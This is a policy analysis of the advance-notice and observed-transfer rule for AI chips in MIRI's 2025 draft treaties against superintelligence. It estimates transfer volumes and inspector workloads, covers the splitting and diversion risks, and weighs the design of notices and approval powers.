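# Advance Notice and Observed Transfers of AI Chips Under a Treaty

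## The proposed rule and what it is for

Under a proposed international treaty on artificial intelligence, a state that planned to move AI chips, whether between two of its own cities or across a border, would notify an international inspectorate beforehand and let inspectors watch. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, set out the fullest version of this procedure in two draft agreements in 2025. Both are meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI so far beyond human ability that it could destroy humanity.

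The first draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared in September 2025 on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its writers say that they are not policymakers and that their numbers are guesses. MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the second draft in November 2025 as an appendix to a longer report.

No such treaty is in force, and the idea has no political backing at present, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI's *Summary*, a short account of the agreement from May 2026, argues that governments often lack the will for a policy until a crisis, a near miss or a surge of public support creates it. This is a reason to have a text ready, though it is not evidence that anyone will sign it. The *Summary*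 also sketches smaller steps that the United States and China might take first.

### Why a treaty would watch chips

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most are GPUs (graphics processing units), such as NVIDIA's H100. Training a model means repeatedly using a body of data to adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The work consists of simple multiplications and additions, which researchers count as floating-point operations, or FLOP. The largest training runs of 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At a realistic pace, a single H100 would need some 16,000 years for a run of that size, while 100,000 of them would need about two months.

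Developers link thousands of chips, usually inside one data centre, which is hard to hide. The notes to the September draft on If Anyone Builds It say that sites with more than 100,000 H100s are conspicuous because of their size and power draw, and that intelligence services can probably find sites a tenth as large. The supply chain is also narrow. NVIDIA designs the great majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors in them, and TSMC depends on lithography machines made by one Dutch company, ASML. Software has no such bottlenecks, since anyone can copy it in minutes. MIRI therefore proposes to control AI development mainly through hardware.

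Under the drafts, each Party (a state that has joined) would keep its larger groups of chips in declared facilities, which are sites it has reported to the treaty's inspectorate and opened to inspection. Owners could keep their chips and go on using them for permitted work, such as running existing models. Inspectors could count the chips and check what they were computing or, where no reliable check existed, make sure they stayed switched off. The drafters consider this the only feasible option at present other than destroying the chips. Mechanisms on the chips might one day let inspectors monitor them remotely, but according to the notes, robust ones are two to five years away.

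In the September draft, the inspectorate is the International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA), a global body modeled on the agencies that police nuclear and chemical weapons. In the November draft, it is the Coalition Technical Body, which coordinates inspections by the Parties themselves. This report uses "monitoring body" for both.

### Covered clusters and the register

Chips differ in computing power, so the drafts measure capacity instead of counting chips. The list of definitions, *Article II* of If Anyone Builds It, uses the H100 as its unit. One H100-equivalent is 990 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 in that format counts as two. The article also expresses the unit as Total Processing Performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. One H100-equivalent is therefore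 990 × 16 = 15,840.

The drafts' central category is the covered chip cluster, which is any set of AI chips, or any networked group of them, with a combined capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count as networked if they are in the same place, if the links between separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work on one task together. A common type of server holds eight H100s, so two of these servers in one building are exactly at the limit, and adding a third creates a covered cluster. Every covered cluster must be in a declared facility. Smaller sets may be kept elsewhere, provided that nobody pools them, rotates them among sites to defeat monitoring, or uses them for prohibited training.

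Each Party must also give the monitoring body a register of its covered clusters within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force. The register lists the location, type and quantity of the chips, any serial numbers or other unique identifiers, and the connections between the chips. The Party must send an updated version at least every 90 days.

The rule on transfers exists to close a gap in registers of this kind, which show only where chips were on the day the Party drew them up. The next update may be three months away, so if a batch leaves a site the day after an update, the register continues to list it there until the next one. The receiving state may file on a different date, so the chips could be in transit or lost for weeks without either state having filed late. Cameras and inspectors at a declared facility cannot track chips that have left it. When the next register showed that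 chips were missing, inspectors would have a list of serial numbers and a period of up to 90 days in which the chips could have disappeared in transit.

### The transfer paragraph in the two drafts

In both drafts, the rule is paragraph 6 of Article V, which covers gathering chips into declared facilities. It is a few sentences long, and the two versions differ in important ways.

| Clause | September 2025 | November 2025 |
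|---|---|---|
| Notice | To the ISIA, at least 14 days before any planned transfer of AI chips, domestic or international | The same, to the Coalition Technical Body |
| Condition for going ahead | The ISIA must have the opportunity to observe | The Coalition Technical Body must approve |
| Observation | Part of the condition itself | A separate sentence promises inspectors the opportunity |
| International transfers | Sending and receiving Parties coordinate with the ISIA on routing, custody and receipt | The same, with the Coalition Technical Body |
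| Emergency transfers | Notice as soon as practicable, with verification afterwards | Notice as soon as practicable to the Coalition Technical Body and the Executive Council; the former verifies that the move happened as reported |

Paragraph 6 requires notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, with no minimum quantity, although the register covers only clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. Read literally, this includes the transfer of a single card, which would lead to a very large number of notices.

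The September text bars a transfer of chips unless the monitoring body has had an opportunity to observe it. If inspectors decline to attend, the transfer may proceed without them. The text also doesn't let the monitoring body refuse a transfer that it distrusts but is free to observe. The November text adds that power by requiring approval.

The change is smaller than it looks, because Article VI of the September draft already forbids any sale or transfer of AI chips that the ISIA has not authorised, with a presumption of approval for transfers within and between Parties. The November wording is also looser than the September rule, which barred any transfer to which the inspectors had not been invited. Failing to invite them would still breach the Parties' duty to the inspectors, but the paragraph does not require a transfer to wait for them once the monitoring body has approved it. A careful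 monitoring body would make the invitation a condition of every approval, but it would be safer to write that condition into the text.

The November draft's clause on emergencies names the Executive Council, the political organ above the monitoring body, as the recipient of reports on emergency moves. The September draft named no recipient. In that draft, the Council had 15 members, with permanent seats for the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. In the November draft, its only members initially are the United States and China, and each can veto the decisions of the Coalition Technical Body. A report to the Council therefore informs both governments of the move.

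MIRI does not appear to have reworded the paragraph since. Scher and colleagues published a 16-page version in conference proceedings in July 2026, compared with more than fifty pages for the full report with its appendices. Its abstract describes the same framework and mentions no change to transfers. In MIRI's May 2026 account, the Coalition Technical Body tracks and approves sales and transfers of advanced AI chips, which is consistent with the November text, and the limit is still 16.

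### What missing chips are worth

Suppose a company wants to move 1,000 servers, each with eight H100 chips, from a declared facility in one member state to a declared facility in another, through a port in a third country. The shipment's 8,000 chips are 500 times the limit for an unmonitored cluster. They would cost about $250 million at the drafters' 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 chips. Paragraph 6 would require 14 days' notice and would require the two member states to coordinate the route, custody and receipt of the cargo, but it gives the third country no role.

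If some of these servers never arrived, the time their chips would need to complete a training run that the treaty forbids would be a better guide to how serious the loss was than their price. Both drafts prohibit any run above 10^24 operations, which the November draft calls the Strict Threshold.

The drafters' own figures give the speed. They assume that a violator would train in an 8-bit number format, in which an H100 can do about twice as many operations a second as in the 16-bit format, and that the chips would achieve half of that maximum. The doubling and the halving cancel out, which leaves about 9.9 × 10^14 useful operations a second for each chip. A day has 86,400 seconds, so for N H100-equivalents:

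days to the Strict Threshold = 10^24 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14 × 86,400 × N) ≈ 11,700 ÷ N

| H100-equivalents | Eight-chip servers | Share of the shipment | Time to the Strict Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 0.2% | 2 years |
| 40 | 5 | 0.5% | 292 days |
| 400 | 50 | 5% | 29 days |
| 8,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 35 hours |

The formula also quantifies the register's weakness. About 130 chips would reach the threshold in 90 days, so if 17 of the 1,000 servers disappeared the day after an update and started work at once, they could finish a prohibited run before the next update was due.

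The times in the table are best read as the shortest plausible ones, because the violator would first have to install the chips, connect them with fast links, and supply them with power and cooling. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so all 8,000 would need 5.6 megawatts before cooling, which calls for a purpose-built site with a heavy grid connection. Forty chips draw 28 kilowatts, which many commercial buildings could supply. A small number of stolen chips would therefore take longer to do the same work but be much easier to house. The drafters call running the chips at half of maximum speed realistic but optimistic, and a crew that managed only a quarter would take twice as long. The formula also assumes that the violator already has the data, the code and the people.

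A second limit is that the threshold is a legal line, not an estimate of where danger begins. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of a run of 10^24 operations at around a million dollars and notes that several models already in circulation had used more, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24. A thief who crossed the line after 35 hours would have broken the treaty without building anything new. But the thief could keep using the chips. If all 8,000 ran for a year at the same speed, they would complete about 2.5 × 10^26 operations, half as many as the largest training runs of 2025. The loss of a whole shipment would be serious mainly because of this continued use, and the days-to-threshold figure understates how serious it would be.

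### The dispute over sixteen chips

All of this depends on the treaty's threshold for monitoring clusters, and critics have called the figure of 16 both too high and too low.

One objection is that the threshold of 16 H100s is far too low. Running at half their maximum 16-bit speed, 16 H100s would need about two thousand years to match the largest training runs of 2025, and those runs had not caused a catastrophe. Even if algorithms improved tenfold, 64 chips running at that speed would need about 50 years, so someone who considers that delay long enough could allow unmonitored clusters of about 64 chips. The higher threshold would spare many small laboratories and companies from moving their machines. MIRI concedes that a well-funded university laboratory owns about 16 H100s.

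Most of the disagreement comes from using different amounts of computation as the standard. The objection is based on runs of 5 × 10^26 operations, and the drafts use a threshold 500 times lower. The drafters also assume a chip speed twice that used in the objection. At that speed, 64 chips would reach the Strict Threshold in six months, and 16 chips would reach it in two years. MIRI defends the low threshold because nobody knows how many operations a superintelligence would take, and compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. It adds that the computation needed for a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year, and perhaps faster recently. At that rate, two years of progress before the treaty took effect would make 16 chips as useful as 144 are now. The treaty's ban on research into better algorithms is meant to slow that trend,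 but it could not undo progress made before the treaty began.

The notes on *If Anyone Builds It* give more practical reasons. Sixteen H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 operations, above which the drafts require a developer to report a run, and two years to reach the prohibited level. People outside the declared facilities could therefore train small models but would find a forbidden run impractical. Very few individuals own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips, so hobbyists would not break the rule by accident. The limit is also a compromise with what can be enforced. The notes say that finding a site with 10,000 chips is probably easy, but that finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult, and a lower limit would make enforcement harder still. Even so, they allow that the limit might have to be lowered to eight chips, which the book treats as clearly safe.

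The opposite complaint, that a limit of 16 is already too low for inspectors to police, also rests on the difficulty of enforcement. MIRI admits that clusters of this size probably can't be monitored reliably, but hopes that someone would notice a training run that lasted two years. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* describes how an evader might gather thousands of GPUs in small groups, each below the reporting limit, and link them over a network. The definition of a covered cluster already forbids this, but inspectors would still have to find the machines. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines whether such methods would defeat rules that rely on large, visible clusters.

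This second complaint seems to me more serious for a rule on transfers, because someone could assemble small hidden groups from chips that go missing in transit. Raising the limit would help little with the shipment of 8,000. Three stray servers in one building make an undeclared covered cluster if the limit is 16, and nine do if it is 64, which is still less than one percent of the cargo.

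## Which movements of chips need notice, and how many there would be

Paragraph 6 applies to "any planned transfer of AI chips", but the November draft never defines a transfer, although Article II defines twenty other terms. The draft's definition of an AI chip is broad. It includes GPUs, neural processing units (small AI processors now common in phones and laptops), and possibly any hardware that could be effectively repurposed for AI. The draft leaves the precise wording to an annex that has not been written. Until it is, mailing a single gaming graphics card could arguably require two weeks' notice.

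The rule is also hard to reconcile with the exemption for small sets of chips in paragraph 2 of the same article. The register doesn't list these chips, so the monitoring body would have no record to match with a notice that one card was moving between two exempt offices. The drafters' notes suggest a narrower rule. The drafters expect Parties to make a reasonable effort to watch sales above one H100-equivalent, but they don't require formal registration and tracking of every loose chip, because they expect few chips to be unaccounted for once the Parties have catalogued the clusters. Read literally, paragraph 6 would still require much of that tracking.

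A smaller problem is that Paragraph 2 exempts only sets of less than 16 H100-equivalents, so a set of exactly 16 is neither exempt nor a covered cluster. Exempting sets of "16 or fewer" would close this gap.

One way to reconcile the two paragraphs is to tie the notice requirement to the register. Moving any chip out of a declared facility would then require notice, or at least a report, because the register lists the chip and inspectors need to know where it went. Moving a chip that is outside the declared facilities would require notice only if the move created or enlarged a covered cluster.

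### The cases a drafter must settle

Paragraph 6 best fits a move from one declared data centre to another, like that of the 1,000 servers. The chips are on one Party's register, leave on a known day, and should appear on another register.

New chips are harder, because they travel before they are on any register. Article VI requires the monitoring body to track them from fabrication, through testing, packaging and assembly, to installation in a declared cluster. A drafter would have to say when a piece of silicon becomes an AI chip that needs notice. A sensible choice is when it leaves the packaging plant with a serial number, since production monitoring covers everything earlier. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how that research group estimates chip sales, notes that companies other than NVIDIA, such as Dell and Supermicro, appear to assemble or sell most servers containing NVIDIA's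 chips. Each chip therefore makes at least two trips after packaging, first to an assembler and then to a data centre.

Moving a rack between halls on one campus can change the locations and connections recorded in the register, and may take the rack out of a camera's view. Two weeks' notice would be excessive. A log entry on the same day should be enough while the rack stays inside a perimeter that inspectors watch, but a rack that has to cross a public road is as exposed as any other cargo.

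Chips can also be sold without being moved, as when a company sells a working data centre, and inspectors then have nothing to watch. Article VI still requires the monitoring body to authorise the sale, with a presumption of denial if the buyer is outside the member states. Once the sale is authorised, only the register needs correcting. Renting out computing time over a network is not a transfer. The draft allows even non-members to do this, because the chips stay under monitoring.

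Small numbers of chips matter mainly when one owner accumulates them. The duty to give notice should therefore depend on how many chips the buyer will own after the purchase. A rule based only on the size of the shipment would not cover someone who already had two H100 servers and bought a third.

Under paragraph 7 of the draft, broken, defective and surplus chips count as working ones until the monitoring body coordinates the certification of their destruction. Parties may not destroy chips without oversight, and nobody may salvage or resell components without express authorisation. This strictness makes sense, because a working chip can easily be labelled broken, and a failed server may contain one dead chip and seven working ones. But it also means that a repair workshop with 17 dead H100s holds a covered cluster and would have to become a declared facility. For scrap, the simplest course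 is to destroy the chips on site in front of inspectors, so that they don't have to be moved.

### How many chips move each day

Epoch AI's estimates for the third quarter of 2025 add up to about 2.7 million AI chips sold, with a combined capacity of 3.9 million H100-equivalents. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, sales in the third quarter of 2026 would have reached about 9.7 million H100-equivalents.

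The number of chips has risen more slowly, because each chip does more. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Venkat Somala and Josh You, 2026) reports that about 800,000 of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, shipped in the third quarter of 2026, with a capacity of 2 million H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 each. A year earlier, a slightly smaller number of TPUs had a capacity of only 0.8 million. NVIDIA's B200 is also worth about 2.5 H100s, and Epoch AI reports that the company had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the quarter ending in July 2026. If the average chip sold in 2026 was worth 2.5 H100s, the quarter's output was close to 4 million chips.

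The number of chips already installed gives a rough check. The newsletter *Weekly* quotes a July 2026 *New York Times* article that put the number of AI chips in data centres worldwide at about 20 million and forecast that it would double roughly every nine months. A stock growing at that pace would have gained about 4.1 million chips in the previous three months. Four million a quarter is about 44,000 a day, enough to fill 5,500 eight-chip servers or 610 of the 72-chip racks in which NVIDIA now sells most of its chips. The figure is approximate. For most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the high end of the range is about twice the low end, and the estimates count delivered chips, which may not be installed for some time.

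Failure rates are less certain. The best-known public figures come from Meta, which reported in 2024 on 54 days of training its Llama 3 model with 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs interrupted the run 148 times, and faults in the GPUs' memory interrupted it another 72 times. That is 220 failures in about 2,400 chip-years, or 9 a year for every 100 chips. Some of these faults clear after a restart, so technicians probably had to remove a smaller share of the chips. Meta's chips were also new and under constant heavy load, and fleets of later models may behave differently. A reasonable allowance for failures is 1 to 9 percent of chips a year.

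The table converts these figures into numbers of transfers. It assumes that each consignment holds 500 chips, or about seven full racks, and that faulty chips are moved one at a time. The figure for moves between data centres is a guess, since operators rarely publish data on them. The scrap figure uses a chip lifespan of three to six years, which Epoch AI considers typical.

| Flow | Assumption | Chips a day | Transfers a day |
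|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | 4 million a quarter, two journeys each | 88,000 | 176 |
| Between data centres | A tenth of 20 million installed chips a year | 5,500 | 11 |
| Scrap | All 20 million replaced every 3 to 6 years | 9,100 to 18,300 | 18 to 37 |
| Repair returns | 1 to 9 percent of installed chips a year | 550 to 4,900 | 550 to 4,900 |

Repairs would produce most of the notices but move few of the chips. Each return also requires a replacement to be shipped the other way, which could double the number of notices. Fewer chips are being scrapped at present than the table suggests, because the stock doubles every nine months and so half of the chips are less than nine months old.

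### How many inspectors that would take

Suppose that two inspectors spend a day at each end of every observed transfer, which makes four inspector-days. Leaving repairs aside and taking the middle of the range for scrap, there would be about 214 transfers a day:

214 × 4 × 365 ≈ 312,000 inspector-days a year

Watching every repair return in the same way would add 0.8 million to 7 million. The estimate leaves out travel, which could be considerable. The draft's example of an accessible site is one a team can reach within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

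No existing inspectorate works on this scale. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has fewer than 300 inspectors. In recent years they have carried out roughly 3,000 inspections and other field checks a year, spending about 14,000 days in the field. The chip inspectorate would need 22 times as many days and would exceed the IAEA's yearly number of inspections in two weeks. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), with a staff of around 500, made 241 inspections of chemical plants a year before the pandemic, which is slightly more than the number of chip transfers there would be in a day. The United States had about a dozen export control officers abroad in 2025 to check what became of sensitive American goods. If each watched one end of one transfer every day, they would cover about 3 percent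 of the ends.

These comparisons somewhat exaggerate the difficulty. An inspector at a loading bay mainly has to identify and count boxes, whereas one at a nuclear plant has to audit records and measure material. More importantly, the calculation treats each transfer as a separate visit. The treaty would already require continuous verification at declared clusters, often by people on site, and the assembly plants that dispatch new servers are far fewer than the consignments they send. If each resident pair could watch five transfers a day, the work would fall to about 62,000 inspector-days a year, or about 310 people working 200 days each. The IAEA's inspectorate is about that size, and governments that believed human survival depended on the treaty could presumably pay for it.

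The treaty might also reduce the flow of new chips, because Article VI lets the Executive Council cap AI chip production at a level that allows replacement and modest expansion. Replacing 20 million chips every three to six years would take 3.3 to 6.7 million new ones a year, compared with about 16 million at the present rate.

The work would be spread very unevenly between countries. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts 72 percent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes for itself. Most first deliveries cross a border because Taiwan makes so many of the processors, but most later moves would be between American sites. The American government would therefore have to accept many more foreign inspectors at its companies' loading bays than the Chinese government would.

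### The first 120 days

The inspectorate would face its heaviest workload before it was fully established. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each Party has to find all of its covered clusters and bring them into declared facilities. Large data centres can stay where they are, but a smaller cluster, such as 100 H100s in a university basement, may have to move to a larger site, and its owner would then use it remotely. The drafters acknowledge that the receiving sites may have to build more space first. If the notice period applies from the first day, only 106 days remain for the moves.

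It is unclear how many chips would have to move. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites that held an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in September 2026. Much of the rest is presumably also at sites large enough for the chips to stay where they are. If 5 percent of the 20 million installed chips had to move, in lots of 100, there would be 10,000 transfers, or 94 a day for three and a half months. At four inspector-days each, they would take 40,000 inspector-days, nearly three times what the IAEA spends in the field in a year. Resident inspectors would help less than they do with new chips, because the shipments would leave from thousands of places that no inspector had visited.

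The register is due on the day the consolidation ends, so inspectors may have no complete list to check chips against during the months when the most chips are being moved. If 100 chips leave a laboratory and 92 arrive, the delivery looks complete to an inspector who does not know that 100 left. The lack of a list also makes it harder to enforce the ban on breaking up clusters to avoid the rules. An owner of three H100 servers might sell one before anyone had recorded the set, and it would be hard to prove later that a covered cluster had ever existed.

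The drafters discuss a staged alternative in which owners of sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would have to declare and centralise their chips in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days, and those with smaller sites later. This would match the work to the inspectorate's growing capacity, but the drafters worry that it would give states more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret data centres.

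Staging would also help less with transfers than it appears to, because the biggest sites do not have to move. The early stages would consist mostly of declarations, and the chips would still be moved near the end. Inspectors most need a list of serial numbers before each cluster leaves. Paragraph 4 already provides for inventory checks and lets the monitoring body demand chain-of-custody records, so the body could ask for this list at departure without a treaty change. A state that intended to cheat would leave chips off the list, but it would have to do so before the move, when the remaining machines and their former owners could still provide evidence of the omission.

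### A minimum size and the splitting problem

Exempting small consignments would reduce the number of notices. If the exemption covered consignments of up to 16 H100-equivalents, to match the cluster limit, it would remove nearly all notices for repairs and all notices for single-card sales.

A rule that required notice only for lots of more than 16 chips would also let the whole shipment of 1,000 servers leave a declared facility without notice. The sender could dispatch the servers in pairs, making 500 lots of exactly 16 chips. If all 8,000 chips were then brought together in an undeclared building with enough power, they could reach the Strict Threshold in 35 hours, compared with two years for a single pair of servers.

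Newer machines make this harder. One server with eight B200s is worth about 20 H100-equivalents, which exceeds the limit, and a rack of 72 is worth 11 times the limit. To stay under it, the sender would have to take the equipment apart. This is possible because each tray in such a rack holds four chips, worth about 10 H100-equivalents, and technicians routinely remove trays.

To counter splitting, paragraph 2 of the draft bans pooling exempt chips and rotating them among sites, and paragraph 3 bans disaggregating, concealing or reassigning chips to evade consolidation or to make a covered cluster no longer count as one. Together these bans would make most versions of the 500-lot scheme illegal. But paragraph 3 concerns the first 120 days, so a Party could argue that its ban does not apply to a cluster broken up years later. Both paragraphs also depend partly on purpose, which gives a defence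 to a sender with a commercial reason for small deliveries. And if small lots need no notice, inspectors would be unlikely to learn of a violation.

The lack of a minimum in paragraph 6 is an advantage here. Under the current text, each of the 500 pairs needs its own notice, so splitting the cargo only creates more paperwork for the sender.

A cumulative limit is a possible compromise. The rule could count everything that leaves a declared facility over 90 days, rather than each lot separately, and exempt only the first 16 H100-equivalents. Sending all 500 pairs from one site without notice would then take more than 120 years. But because the allowance would apply to every site, a Party with 1,000 declared facilities could move 16,000 H100s a quarter without notice, twice the original shipment. An exemption is therefore safest when it covers only chips that were never on the register. For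 registered chips, it is better to lighten the reporting than to remove it.

### Standing notices, pooled reports and random observation

Standing notices would suit shipments of new chips. An assembler that sends racks to the same data centre every week could file one notice each quarter, giving the route, the carrier and the expected quantities, and then send the serial numbers before each departure. Ownership of AI chips is concentrated enough for this to work. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If 500 regular routes carried all the new chips, 2,000 notices a year would replace about 64,000.

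A standing notice would reduce paperwork, but inspectors would still have as many consignments to watch, and a fixed timetable would be useful to thieves. The monitoring body would also have less time to question any single delivery, because it would approve a pattern in advance. A sender could add an extra lorry to a busy week, or send one with half its load, and the standing notice alone would not show it, so the list of serial numbers should be a condition of each departure.

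For repairs, each declared facility could submit one monthly report of the chips it had sent away, received back or replaced. With 1,000 facilities, that would mean 12,000 reports a year instead of as many as 1.8 million notices. The number of chips an operator could divert between reports depends on the size of the site. A data centre with 100,000 H100s and a failure rate of 9 percent a year would return about 750 chips a month. If its operator held these back and diverted them together just after filing a report, a training run on them could reach the Strict Threshold in about 16 days, before the next report was due. With weekly reports, the batch would be about 175 chips and the run would take 67 days. Small sites could safely report monthly, but the largest should report weekly.

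If 1 percent of repair returns disappeared, between 2,000 and 18,000 chips would go missing worldwide each year, and each loss would look like an ordinary lost parcel. Reports should therefore list the serial numbers of chips still away from the site, so that a chip absent for months stands out.

Observing a random selection of transfers would reduce the time inspectors need. The draft doesn't require inspectors to attend transfers, so the monitoring body could start selecting at random without an amendment. Observing a tenth of the transfers would cut the visit-based estimate to about 31,000 inspector-days, still twice what the IAEA manages. The sender must not know in advance which transfers will be observed, or a sender who wants to divert chips will wait for an unobserved load.

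If inspectors select consignments at a rate p and someone diverts chips from k consignments, the chance that inspectors attend at least one of those k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a selection rate of 10 percent, the chance is about even for seven diverted consignments and 90 percent for 22. Inspectors who attend may still miss the diversion, since they may check only a sample of the boxes.

Under random selection, a thief who needs only one consignment has a 90 percent chance of avoiding inspectors, and that consignment could contain all 8,000 chips. The monitoring body should therefore attend every large transfer and select randomly only among smaller ones. This brings back part of the splitting problem, because an operator could divide a large transfer into small ones. If the 1,000 servers went out as 500 notified pairs and the operator diverted three pairs, inspectors would have a 73 percent chance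 of missing all three. Unless someone compared serial numbers at the destination, the 48 missing chips could finish a prohibited run in about eight months.

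## Giving notice and deciding whether a transfer may go ahead

Inspectors can compare serial numbers at a destination only if they received a list before the chips left, and the advance notice is the obvious place for that list. Neither MIRI draft describes what a notice should contain. Paragraph 6 sets the 14 days but does not specify the notice's form.

The nearest model is the export notice used in nuclear inspection. The IAEA's *Subsidiary Arrangement* (2017) is a template for the working rules between the agency and a state under its safeguards, the checks that keep nuclear material in peaceful use. It includes a form for announcing an export. The state fills in the quantity and composition of the material, the number of items, the type of container and any features that would allow it to be sealed, the destination and the means of transport. The state also gives when and where inspectors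 could check the material before packing, the likely dates of dispatch and arrival, and the point at which the receiving state becomes responsible for it.

A notice for chips needs nearly all of this. It should also list serial numbers, give a reason for the move, and show that the receiving site has the power and space for what it is getting. For the 1,000 servers, with invented dates and site numbers, it might look like this:

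| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sender | Declared facility A-14, State A |
| Receiver | Declared facility B-03, State B, under the same owner |
| Chips | 8,000 H100s in 1,000 eight-chip servers (8,000 H100-equivalents) |
| Serial numbers | Attached list of servers, with the eight chips in each |
| Reason | The owner is closing Hall 2 at A-14 |
| Date of notice | 1 March |
| Packing | 15 to 18 March, in Hall 2 |
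| Departure and arrival | 19 March; about 12 April |
| Route and carrier | Road, then sea through a port in State C, then road; carrier named; exact plan to follow |
| Change of responsibility | When the cargo lands in State B |
| Readiness at B-03 | 250 empty racks; 14 megawatts of spare power, including cooling |

The last line would be the hardest for a dishonest sender to fake. A server of this kind draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 1,000 of them need about 10 megawatts before cooling. If B-03 had only 3 megawatts to spare, it could run about 300 servers at most, and the monitoring body would want to know where the other 700 were going. The stated reason is weak evidence by itself because it is easy to invent, but inspectors can check it later. For example, if an owner says it is closing a hall, they can check whether it orders new chips for that hall in May.

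The Party must give notice, not the company that owns the chips, so the company has to tell its own government earlier. American chemical exporters already work this way. The United States must give an international inspectorate 30 days' notice before it ships the most dangerous chemicals. *Advance notification and annual report of all exports and imports*, a rule of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, requires the exporter to notify the bureau 45 days ahead. Officials then have 15 days to check the notice and pass it on. If governments took a week over chip notices, companies would have to file three weeks before packing.

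### What the monitoring body does in fourteen days

A chip treaty should count the 14 days' notice back from the day technicians start crating the servers. "Fourteen days before a planned transfer" could also mean 14 days before the lorries leave, but by then the servers are crated and inspectors can't read the serial numbers without unpacking them. INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's 1972 model for safeguards agreements, likewise counts back from the day the state prepares the material for shipping. In the example, the 14 days therefore end on 15 March, although the cargo leaves on the 19th.

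The monitoring body would start by matching the list to State A's register. A computer can compare 8,000 serial numbers in seconds, but resolving mismatches takes longer. The register may be 90 days old. At a failure rate of 1 to 9 percent a year, operators would have replaced between 20 and 180 of the 8,000 chips in that time, so even an accurate list would not match. Regular repair reports would explain most of these differences, and a call to the site might explain the rest. A serial number that the register places at another site is more worrying, because either the register is wrong or the sender has padded the list to hide that chips are missing from Hall 2.

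The body should also check the receiver by confirming that B-03 is a declared facility in a member state, that its operator expects the shipment, and that the empty racks exist. Inspectors already stationed there could do this in an afternoon. State B should file its own notice too, so that the body finds any disagreement about quantities or dates before the chips leave.

Assigning inspectors could use up the whole notice period. Under INFCIRC/153, a state has 30 days to accept or reject each inspector the agency proposes. If the chip inspectorate proposed inspectors only after receiving a notice, the servers could be at sea before State A had to reply. Parties would have to accept a pool of inspectors and give them visas in advance. The IAEA's template provides for multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year.

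An answer by day 10 would leave the sender four days to confirm or cancel the packers. Under the IAEA's template, the agency replies as soon as it receives a notice, but only to tell the state whether it intends to inspect. That would suit large chip transfers, which inspectors should always attend. It would be a mistake for smaller transfers chosen at random for inspection, because a sender who learns on day 2 that no inspectors are coming has 12 days to exploit that. For those, the monitoring body should approve the transfer without saying whether inspectors will attend.

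### A right to observe or a power to approve

Suppose the check finds 400 serial numbers that the register places at a different site. Under the November version of paragraph 6, the monitoring body would withhold approval until State A explains the discrepancy. Under the September version, it could only watch the transfer, and would have to use Article VI to hold the cargo.

There is a decent case for letting the inspectorate observe shipments but not stop them. It could not then block a shipment for bad reasons, and governments may find it easier to accept. The IAEA has worked this way for half a century. Its inspectors may identify, measure and seal an export before it leaves, but INFCIRC/153 provides that the transfer "shall not be delayed in any way" by anything the agency does or plans to do. The agency also may not delay the unpacking of an import.

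The nuclear example is weaker support for requiring notice alone than it seems, because a national authority has normally licensed the export already and the agency only has to keep track of the material. A chip treaty that left the decision to the sending state would be trusting the government most likely to be involved in a diversion. Stolen chips can also be used as soon as they have power and a network. A power to refuse shipments of this size is worth the extra burden it puts on transfers.

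Both drafts soften that power with the presumptions in Article VI, which favour approving transfers among Parties and denying transfers to anyone outside the treaty. In practice, a presumption determines who has to give reasons. The transfer of the 1,000 servers should go ahead unless the monitoring body can identify a problem. If State B left the treaty on 10 March, the sender would instead have to show why the chips should go there.

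Neither draft lists the problems that would justify a refusal. Without a list, the body could refuse a sound shipment on vague grounds, and an honest sender whose shipment had a real problem would not know what to correct. A short list would be enough: serial numbers that don't match, a receiver that is undeclared or lacks the power to run the chips, inspectors who cannot get access, and earlier losses that the sender or receiver has not explained.

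The veto in the November draft is harder to limit. Article III sets no deadline for a veto by the United States or China and doesn't require reasons. The veto can only stop transfers, because vetoing a refusal still leaves the transfer without approval. The presumption in Article VI does not clearly bind a Council member who uses the veto, and the draft provides no way to override a veto. In practice, then, a politically sensitive shipment would go ahead unless the United States or China objected.

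Each government could retaliate against the other's vetoes, which would probably discourage casual use. But the threat is uneven because 72 percent of recent AI computing capacity is in the United States, so China would have many more American transfers to block than the United States would have Chinese ones. Other Parties would have no veto and could find their own shipments held up by a dispute between the two. The September draft avoids these problems because its 15-member Council decides most matters by majority and no member has a veto.

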